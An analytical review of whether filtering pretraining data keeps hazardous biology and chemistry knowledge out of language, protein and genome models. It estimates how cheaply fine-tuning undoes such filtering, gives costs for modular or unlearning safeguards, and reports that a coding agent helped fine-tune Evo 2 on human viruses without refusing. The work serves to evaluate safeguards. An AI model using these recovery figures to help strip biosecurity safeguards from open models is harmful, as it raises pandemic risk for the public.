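In the closest thing to a frontier test, cutting biology data from pretraining did not seem to make a model worse at biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with the CBRN filters from GPT-4o and also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that had not had the same reduction in biology data. The two perform similarly on general science and mathematics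 tests, so if the reduction had worked, o4-mini should have been better at biology. After training both models not to refuse, the researchers found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. Either way, halving a dataset is a fairly weak intervention, because a model may need much less than the remaining half to learn a subject. The comparison is also less controlled than one between two models that differ only in their data. The paper does not establish what the CBRN filters achieved, because it has no version of gpt-oss trained without them.

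Casper and colleagues suggest that this result conflicts with the positive ones because the effects of filtering may depend on how developers implement it. Few developers describe their implementation in enough detail to compare it with others.

A large model can still score high on a test of hazardous biology after some filtering. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 86.3% on the full WMDP-Bio test, level with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4%. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53%. Shortcuts inflate all three scores, and without an unfiltered gpt-oss, nobody can calculate how much filtering lowered its score. But the result rules out reading OpenAI's filtering claim to mean that the model lacks the biology knowledge tested by WMDP.

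Filtering may be harder at this scale. A filter that misses the same share of hazardous documents will leave about 27 times as many in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens as in one of 550 billion tokens with the same mix of text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend they found could reverse, because sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get through. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

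I think the small-model results are good evidence that filtering can keep specialised knowledge out of a model, but weak evidence of how much a frontier model would still know after the same filtering. Measuring that would require matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several larger sizes, tested on questions that the unfiltered models can mostly answer.

### Chemistry

The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner than on biology. None of these studies separately reports how filtering changes a language model's knowledge of chemical weapons. Chen and colleagues combine chemistry with other subjects in both their harmful questions and their natural science test, so a large effect on biology could hide a small one on chemistry, or the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can't provide the missing evidence, because they included chemistry text in its training data as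 examples of what to keep.

Several developers publish scores on WMDP-Chem, the test's 408 chemistry questions, but these scores are a poor guide to whether a developer filtered its training data. A model can score low because its developer concentrated on something else, such as code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores of 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b and, for two models built for programming, 65.9% for Qwen3-Coder and 64.6% for Code World Model. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam 62.4%, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2% for the models it compares. Yet gpt-oss is the model with documented CBRN filtering, and Beam's documentation describes no filter for weapons.

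*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a human expert baseline of 43.3% on WMDP-Chem and reports that every frontier model it tested scored well above that. A chemistry filter would have to remove more than 60% of a model's score above chance to bring it from 75% down to the expert baseline. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed a smaller share on multiple-choice biology questions, and the model they filtered was much weaker.

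Chemistry may also be harder to filter. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) searched language-model training data in several languages and found very high counts for well-known compounds such as glycerine and nitric acid, mostly in text unrelated to weapons. Blocking documents that mention them would remove a lot of ordinary chemistry. Some rarer terms point much more clearly to chemical weapons, but many of those turned up in non-English text, which a filter trained only on English could easily miss.

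## How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the subject that the developer left out. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training of a released model to restore or add a dangerous capability. Filtering can't prevent it, because a network that could have learned virology during pretraining can still learn it afterwards. But filtering may increase the tokens, compute or money needed to make a filtered model as capable in that subject as its unfiltered counterpart.

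### The attack on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, going through them twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. This was very good data for an attacker because some of the test questions came from these papers. The researchers attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its weights and twice with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Mixing in encyclopedia articles did not make the attack stronger.

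Before anyone modified the models, applying circuit breaking to an unfiltered model worked about as well as filtering. Under the same attack, the circuit-breaking model's score returned to the level of the unprotected model after only a little fine-tuning, as is usual for post-training safeguards. The filtered models relearned the subject much more slowly.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not improve, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is probably the clearest evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge rather than suppress it.

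O'Brien and colleagues also tried altering a model's internal activity as it read each question, without changing the weights. They tuned the alteration on 32 sample questions. It was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it did not work on the fill-in questions. Thirty-two questions can't teach much virology, and the researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing.

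The resistance to fine-tuning also seems limited to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. A developer that filtered out "harmful content" in general therefore can't rely on the tamper resistance the researchers measured for biology.

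### Two accounts of the same attack

Two papers give different accounts of what fine-tuning on the 305 million tokens achieved. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that every model improved on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one afterward. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute and others published in October 2026, cites the same experiment as evidence that up to 305 million tokens recover the lost performance. It puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. Researchers from the Institute worked on both papers.

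According to the people who ran the attack, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens restored some of the lost knowledge, and a full recovery would take more. Their account is better evidence than the later paper, which reports attacks on protein models and has no new measurement of these language models.

It is unclear how much more fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning attack before the filtered models had caught up with the unfiltered baseline, and they plot the scores after the attack but do not list them. They call a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below the baseline after the attack, so a model that had regained nine tenths of the difference would still qualify. Before the attack, the filtered models were only about 8 to 12 points behind, depending on the filter and the type of question.

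### Steps, tokens and dollars

O'Brien and colleagues measure the attack in training steps and tokens, while the Institute's paper gives its cost in dollars, and the choice of unit affects how long the attack seems.

A step is one update of the model's weights. Each fine-tuning step in this attack used about 30,000 tokens of text, while each pretraining step used 4.2 million. The entire 10,000-step attack therefore used about as much text as 73 of the model's roughly 131,000 training steps.

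Steps are also a poor way to compare attacks, because the number of examples in each step varies. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies whose longest attacks ran for 8 to 3,000 steps. One of these, by Qi and colleagues, ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 64,000 examples in all. The new attack ran for 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 160,000 in all, which is ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

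Counting tokens makes it possible to compare the attack with the original training:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.06%.

Half of those tokens were repeats, because the models read every paper twice. The attacker needed only about 150 million tokens of distinct text.

The Institute's paper converts tokens into dollars using O'Brien and colleagues' report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. It assumes those 17 hours cover all four fine-tuning runs, and estimates that a run updating all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, that run costs about $50.

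A separate calculation gives about the same answer. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the attack required

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip of this kind running at about a third of its peak speed would take just over ten hours to do that. Pretraining the model took about 15,600 hours on slightly older H100 chips, which would cost around $60,000 at $4 an hour.

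A University of Oxford announcement describes filtering as "over ten times more effective" than earlier methods. Undoing filtering can still cost less than $100, because the earlier methods cost almost nothing to undo. At $50 for 10,000 steps, the 500 steps that might defeat a good post-training safeguard cost $2.50. Undoing filtering could cost more than ten times that, and almost anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model could still afford it.

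Fine-tuning with $50 of compute did not fully restore the knowledge, but even if full recovery took ten times as much fine-tuning, the compute would cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

### Finding the text

O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than compute. They suggest that collecting high-quality text for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

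That estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so the work was in choosing them. The estimate could be too low because text about actual weapons may be much harder to find or write. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

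The Institute's estimate leaves these costs out. The Institute assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and notes that some people may not know how to fine-tune a language model. The $50 therefore covers only the fine-tuning itself, for someone who already has the data and the skill. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish resistance to tampering from robustness against it. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and hope only that it will hold back "data-scarce actors".

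### What counts as recovery

Other studies kept going until the filtered model caught up, but they used different measures of catching up. The number of tokens it took varies enormously:

| Study | Parameters | Measure of recovery | Tokens needed after document filtering |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Score on WMDP-Bio | More than 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on biology text | 85–92 million |
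| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million |

A likely reason for the pattern is the kind of text involved. Model size can't explain it, because the smallest of the three models needed hundreds of times as many tokens as the one with a billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages, then fine-tuned and tested them on PubMed papers. Such fine-tuning teaches a model both the style and the content of medical papers. The filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered one at predicting these papers while still having less medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and measured loss on its biology articles, so their model would already have learned the style of the test text, and fine-tuning would have gained less by teaching it.

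Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies with the filtering method. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity towards a random pattern on the subject it is meant to forget. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each matched an unfiltered model's loss. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Token-filtered models needed 3 times as many when the medical words stayed in the training text as context, and 13 times as many when the researchers blanked them out.

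Shilov and colleagues found a larger gap, about sevenfold, between document filtering and RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than tenfold, but they compared filtering with circuit breaking, used a larger model and tested it on exam questions. A developer that quotes the tenfold figure for its own document filter is relying on the most favourable of these three results.

### Recovery cost and model size

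Larger models might be harder to restore because they have more to catch up on, or easier because they learn faster from each example. Glarou and Jaggi's results can support either view. Their smallest document-filtered model, with 113 million parameters, needed 130,000 tokens to recover, and their largest, with 1.03 billion, needed 100,000. The largest had also trained on about nine times as much text, so as a share of pretraining tokens it needed only about a twelfth as many. But the larger model uses about nine times as much compute per token, so its recovery took about seven times as much compute.

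Rathi and Radford measure the compute needed to restore the knowledge as a share of pretraining compute. That share was smaller for their larger models. It fell more steeply with model size for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's relative advantage grew. In the Institute's protein models, the compute for recovery cost more as model size increased, but still less than $80 for the largest model.

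The estimated cost of attacking a leading model depends heavily on whether fine-tuning is measured in tokens or as a share of the training tokens. Suppose an attacker downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. If 305 million tokens of fine-tuning have the same effect on a model of any size, the compute costs about $400 at $4 per H100-hour. If the attacker instead needs the same share of the training tokens as in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, fine-tuning takes 8.3 billion tokens and costs about $11,500.

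A determined group could afford either amount. Finding enough text could be a bigger problem. Even with two passes over the data, training on 8.3 billion tokens would require about 27 times as much distinct text as the WMDP biology set contains, and that much may not have been written about a narrow subject. Nobody can say which assumption is closer to the truth without matched pairs of large models.

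### Training against the subject

Filtering leaves a model untrained on a subject. Some researchers have tried to go further and train the model to be bad at it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two kinds of misinformation by mixing each into the mid-training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce both by rewriting WMDP's biology papers. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the technical content with constant references to high-school cell biology. Neither version made the models much more resistant to attack. The models relearned the subject slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests they did no better than models with filtering alone, and sometimes worse. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology familiarised the models with the vocabulary and made it easier for them to guess.

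Glarou and Jaggi's DETER method uses real documents instead. It pretrains the model on their filtered corpus, but after every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step on documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus, but in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, with θ for the weights, η for the size of a step and *L* for the loss, the two kinds of step are:

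- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇*L*(remaining text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + *c*η∇*L*(medical text)

The gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting it improves the model's predictions, and adding it makes them worse. The constant *c* controls the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training continues throughout, so it can repair much of the damage that suppression does to other abilities.

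The table below shows how many million tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The RMU column is for the document-filtered model after unlearning.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
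| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to about 20 times in the largest. The comparison across sizes is not exact, because the researchers used weaker suppression in the largest model to protect its general abilities. This weaker suppression barely affected the loss on general text, but it harmed performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

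Recovering the knowledge after DETER still takes very little fine-tuning in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. By the same arithmetic as before, an H100 would process them in about 40 seconds, at a cost of about four cents. Without suppression, the cost would be a fraction of a cent. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within their attack budget.

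They also ran a longer attack on their two largest models and measured how well the models answered medical questions. DETER stayed ahead of document filtering to the end, but its lead over token filtering disappeared.

A side experiment with DETER shows that a safeguard's score at release can be a poor guide to how well it resists fine-tuning. Training software keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to compute each update. DETER normally keeps one set of averages for ordinary steps and another for suppression. When the researchers used a single set for both in a small model, its loss on medical papers before fine-tuning was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for the normal version. This suggested that the model had much less medical knowledge, but nearly all the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Both versions needed about 1.6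 times as many tokens to recover as a model with filtering alone.

### Confining the subject to removable parts

Another approach, gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024), leaves the hazardous documents in the corpus but confines most of what the model learns from them to a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

Shilov and colleagues tested a version of gradient routing on Wikipedia. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for biology, it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore the model's knowledge of the subject, as many as after their stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million.

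Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They give each layer of the network a large core and several small modules, one for each subject. In their main experiment, training worked as follows:

1. A batch of virology papers passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core only half the time.
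2. A batch of general text always updates the core. One time in five, the software also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work both with and without it.
3. After training, the developer switches off the modules for any subjects that the model should not know.

With four modules, one training run can produce 16 combinations of subjects. Filtering would require a separate run for each.

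Roland and colleagues tested this on a model of 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a lower ratio means worse predictions. This is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. The modular model came close to matching five separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lost, using a fifth of the training compute.

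The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. The modular model resisted relearning about as well as the filtered ones, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. This is a small attack, and the researchers expect a larger one to partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. They used the same amount of fine-tuning data for every model from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the original training data grew about a hundredfold, so the attack was relatively much smaller for the larger models. They point out that this helps explain why those models seem more resistant.

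Modules have a clearer advantage over filtering when labels are missing. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, so filtering left the unlabelled virology papers in the corpus. The filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were not supposed to learn, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. The researchers suggest the same explanation as for Shilov and colleagues' method, that the module absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled papers.

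Nobody has tested any of this on a frontier model. Roland and colleagues measured loss rather than performance on exams or practical tasks, and they don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation between the core and its modules.

They suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights. Such a model could be trained on thousands of virology papers, yet the released version might contain about as little virology knowledge as a filtered model. DETER also trains on the hazardous documents, though in reverse. In both cases, finding hazardous text in the training data would not show that the released model has the hazardous capability. The fine-tuning tests still apply because they measure the weights that people download.

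Modular training also creates a risk that filtering doesn't, because a developer that keeps its deleted modules, perhaps to serve trusted customers, would have to protect them from theft. Roland and colleagues found that gradually switching a module back on restores the model's knowledge of that module's subject to the level of an ordinary model. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has only 49 million parameters, and someone who obtained one could add it to the public weights without any fine-tuning.

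## Filtering in protein and genome models

Some developers of biological AI models also filter their training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so researchers can train the same kinds of neural network on them as on English. Filtering these sequences is easier than filtering text because public databases record which organism each one came from. A developer who wants to leave out viruses can look up the label instead of training a classifier to identify them. Experiments on these models therefore come fairly close to testing a filter that misses nothing.

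### What the models do and why developers share them

Protein and genome language models learn by predicting letters in a sequence. ESM-2, a family of protein models, learned to fill in the 15% of amino acids that were hidden in each protein. Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Mutations that such models assign a low probability to often harm the organism, so these probabilities can roughly predict a mutation's effect.

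Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe training Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and using it to assess mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The model can also generate new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that researchers fine-tuned it to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat resistant infections. The worry is that someone could misuse similar abilities to alter a virus that infects people.

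Most of this work comes from universities, where sharing is normal. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. Developers shared the code to run 58% of them and the training data for 46%, but the weights for only 23%. A few open models still have a wide influence, because researchers built about one in five of the models by fine-tuning an existing one, most often ESM-2. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and training data so that other scientists could examine, reproduce and build on the work.

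In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) call filtering the default safeguard for these models. But excluding frontier language models, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the models in its database. Of those with safeguards, 35% used data filtering and 65% used some post-training technique, which is consistent with a group of 17 models, six of which used filtering. Filtering is the usual choice mainly among the best-known open models, such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

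Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) out of its training data, but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. ESM3-open is the downloadable version of a model that can design new proteins. According to *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, its developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes a protein's function.

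Other developers have kept viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model for studying viruses. Its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Leaving viruses out also has a drawback, because the same knowledge can help in designing vaccines.

Brixi and colleagues tested whether their filter had worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses badly, its probabilities did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned, and when the researchers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were close to random. They also warned that further training might undo the safeguard. The tests show that Evo 2 was weak on viruses at release, but without an unfiltered version to compare it with, they can't show how much of that weakness the filter caused.

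### Twenty-three matched models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues supplied the missing comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the October 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and others. They trained their own models on the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full corpus had about 50 million protein sequences, from which they removed one of four nested sets:

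| Tier | What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers used two narrower tiers, covering pathogens on official control lists and influenza A, only for testing. They trained an unfiltered model and all four filtered ones at each size except the largest, where they trained only the unfiltered, tier-0 and tier-1 versions. In total, they trained 23 models, each on about 315 billion tokens.

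They tested the models on three tasks. The simplest is filling in a hidden amino acid, which is also the task the models were trained on. If a model gives the correct amino acid a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, in units called nats. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, and a perfect prediction gives 0.

The second task is predicting the effects of mutations. Laboratories have made large numbers of variants of certain proteins and measured how well each one works. The researchers ranked these variants by the probability the model assigned to each, then compared that ranking with the laboratory ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. They used 217 sets of measurements, 31 of them for viral proteins.

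The third task tested whether the models contained information about a protein's folded shape. Amino acids far apart in the chain can touch once the protein folds. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each network's internal activity to predict these contacts, then checked how many of the predicted contacts were real.

### Most of the loss was in one virus family

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their predictions of other proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability than its unfiltered counterpart. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size.

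The correlation for mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in the one with 3 billion, but did not clearly fall in smaller models. Contact prediction fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins in the largest model and rose slightly on non-viral proteins.

The gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral mutation correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with the tier-1 filter, or 36% as much. That percentage is uncertain, with a range from 13% to 60%. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. Even with filtering, a larger model still predicted viral mutations better than a smaller one, as Rathi and Radford found for medical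 knowledge.

These averages hide large differences between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model with the tier-1 filter, the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss among virus families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family where the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. It fell by 0.342 across six sets of measurements. Simple arithmetic shows how much those six matter:

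- total fall over all 31 viral sets: 31 × 0.124 ≈ 3.84
- fall from the six retrovirus sets: 6 × 0.342 ≈ 2.05
- average fall over the other 25: (3.84 − 2.05) / 25 ≈ 0.07

For the influenza family, the fall was only 0.018 across nine sets. If a developer quoted the average, it would be a poor guide to influenza, a far more obvious pandemic threat.

The likely reason is that a filter can only remove what the unfiltered model would have learned. The largest unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviruses and at least 1.64 on every other family, and filtering tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered models predicted well. ESM-2 models are weak on viruses compared with other protein models, so the same filter might have a larger effect on a better model. More training might also increase the effect. Maiwald and colleagues stopped at 150,000 steps, while the original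 ESM-2 developers ran 500,000, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at 650 million and 3 billion parameters was still widening when training ended.

Experts disagree about whether a model can work out a virus's properties from other data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review, reports that some doubt that excluding pathogen data limits much, because protein design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Results from the protein models mostly count against this view. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models needed examples from each one. However, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well the virus functions, so some knowledge carried over from ordinary proteins.

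Removing more data helped, but not in proportion to the amount removed. At 650 million parameters, the tier-0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the tier-3 filter, and the resulting increase in viral loss was 1.6 times as large. The tier-0 filter didn't measurably harm non-viral predictions, so a developer of a model like this has little reason to choose the narrower tier-3 filter.

### What recovery cost

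The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins for up to 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered when it first matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

They give the cost in exaFLOPs. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At six operations per parameter per token, all 5,000 steps on the largest model took about

6 × 3 billion × 1.31 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 24 exaFLOPs.

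An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the researchers used. They assumed that fine-tuning would achieve 34% of that speed, or about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour. At that rate, 24 exaFLOPs take about 20 hours and cost just under $80 at $4 an hour.

The largest model caught up on amino-acid prediction somewhere between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, for a cost of $47 to $79. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. The other dollar figures in this table apply the same conversion to their results for the tier-0 filter:

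| Parameters | Amino-acid prediction | Cost | Mutation effects | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The $47 to $79 is the cost of the slowest recovery, so it overstates the cost for the viruses that matter most. The amino-acid column covers proteins from bacteriophages and unclassified viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery on those proteins took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, but recovery on control-list pathogens took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. The model had recovered on influenza A and the remaining human-infecting viruses by the first test, at a cost of $2 or less.

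The compute needed for recovery rises with model size, and the researchers suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. This is partly because larger models use more compute per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one. If both needed the same number of tokens, the larger would recover at about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range. The 650-million-parameter model needed more tokens than the smaller ones, but the data don't establish whether that number kept growing at larger sizes.

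The largest biological models in Epoch AI's database have up to about 100 billion parameters. If a model that size also recovered within 1.31 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the fine-tuning would cost about $2,600. This estimate is extrapolated from models at most a thirtieth as large.

The fine-tuning that restored the 650-million-parameter models' performance on viruses also raised their loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a small drawback for someone interested only in viruses. On some individual sets of viral measurements, the fine-tuned models still performed slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

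The researchers also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on permitted data (laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins), and its viral mutation correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, but on a separate set of viral measurements the fine-tuning closed only 33% of the gap. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored well above the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such gain when they fine-tuned their filtered language models on Wikipedia. This may be because training on the protein measurements improved the model's ability to rank mutations, a task that is much the same for viral proteins as for others, while training on Wikipedia provided nothing closely related to the questions in WMDP-Bio.

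The dollar figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the viral sequences. This is reasonable for proteins, since most of the data is public. The researchers tested only fine-tuning of all the weights, so a cheaper attack may exist. They also don't estimate how much their results matter for biological risk. Producing a working weapon would take much more than a rise in correlation, and no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model.

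### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Two groups have tried to undo the effects of Evo 2's data filtering, both using the version with 7 billion parameters. Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages. They scored the models by perplexity, which is 4 for a model that guesses evenly among DNA's four letters and lower for one that predicts better.

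The original model's median perplexity was 3.83 on the 12 test viruses, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on human viruses lowered it to 3.55. The bacteriophage control reached 3.73, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. On the 110 viruses in the training set, perplexity fell much further, from 3.84 to 2.16, so the fine-tuned model had mostly learned the viruses it was trained on.

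The researchers also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape antibodies. None of the training data included that virus. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation. A score of 0.5 is chance. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the original and the bacteriophage version did no better than chance. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

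So fine-tuning restored or created a weak ability to make these predictions, and someone who wanted them would do better with the specialised tool. Black and colleagues may have underestimated what fine-tuning can achieve, because they had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process from a million letters to about 4,000. They tested only predictions, not the design of new sequences.

This kind of fine-tuning used to require considerable skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the experiment in a weekend in March 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The experiment cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Median perplexity on the test viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but there were so few viruses that the change was again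 not statistically significant. Lukosiute also had training code that another team had published since the first study. The researchers judge the risk from the altered model to be low because other public models already predict viruses better.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader set of tests called BioRiskEval. It measures how well a model predicts the genomes of human viruses, the effects of mutations in their proteins, and the lethality of influenza A strains in mice.

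They first tested how far fine-tuning generalises. After less than one H100-hour of fine-tuning on related species, which costs about $3 at $4 an hour, Evo 2 predicted a held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Generalising to a different genus, the next larger grouping, was much harder. In one virus family, perplexity on the held-out genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in another it did not fall significantly. This agrees with the protein study's finding that models need data from close relatives of a virus.

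Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 28.9 H100-hours, at a cost of about $116, raised its average correlation on mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, which its developers trained without a virus filter. But ESM-2 is a different model and is weak on viruses, so this comparison doesn't show that Evo 2 reached the level it would have had without filtering.

Wei and colleagues got nearly the same improvement without changing Evo 2's weights, by training linear probes (simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity) on 5,600 measured mutations. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.159 on other mutations from the same experiments. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that Evo 2 had learned something about viral mutations despite the filter.

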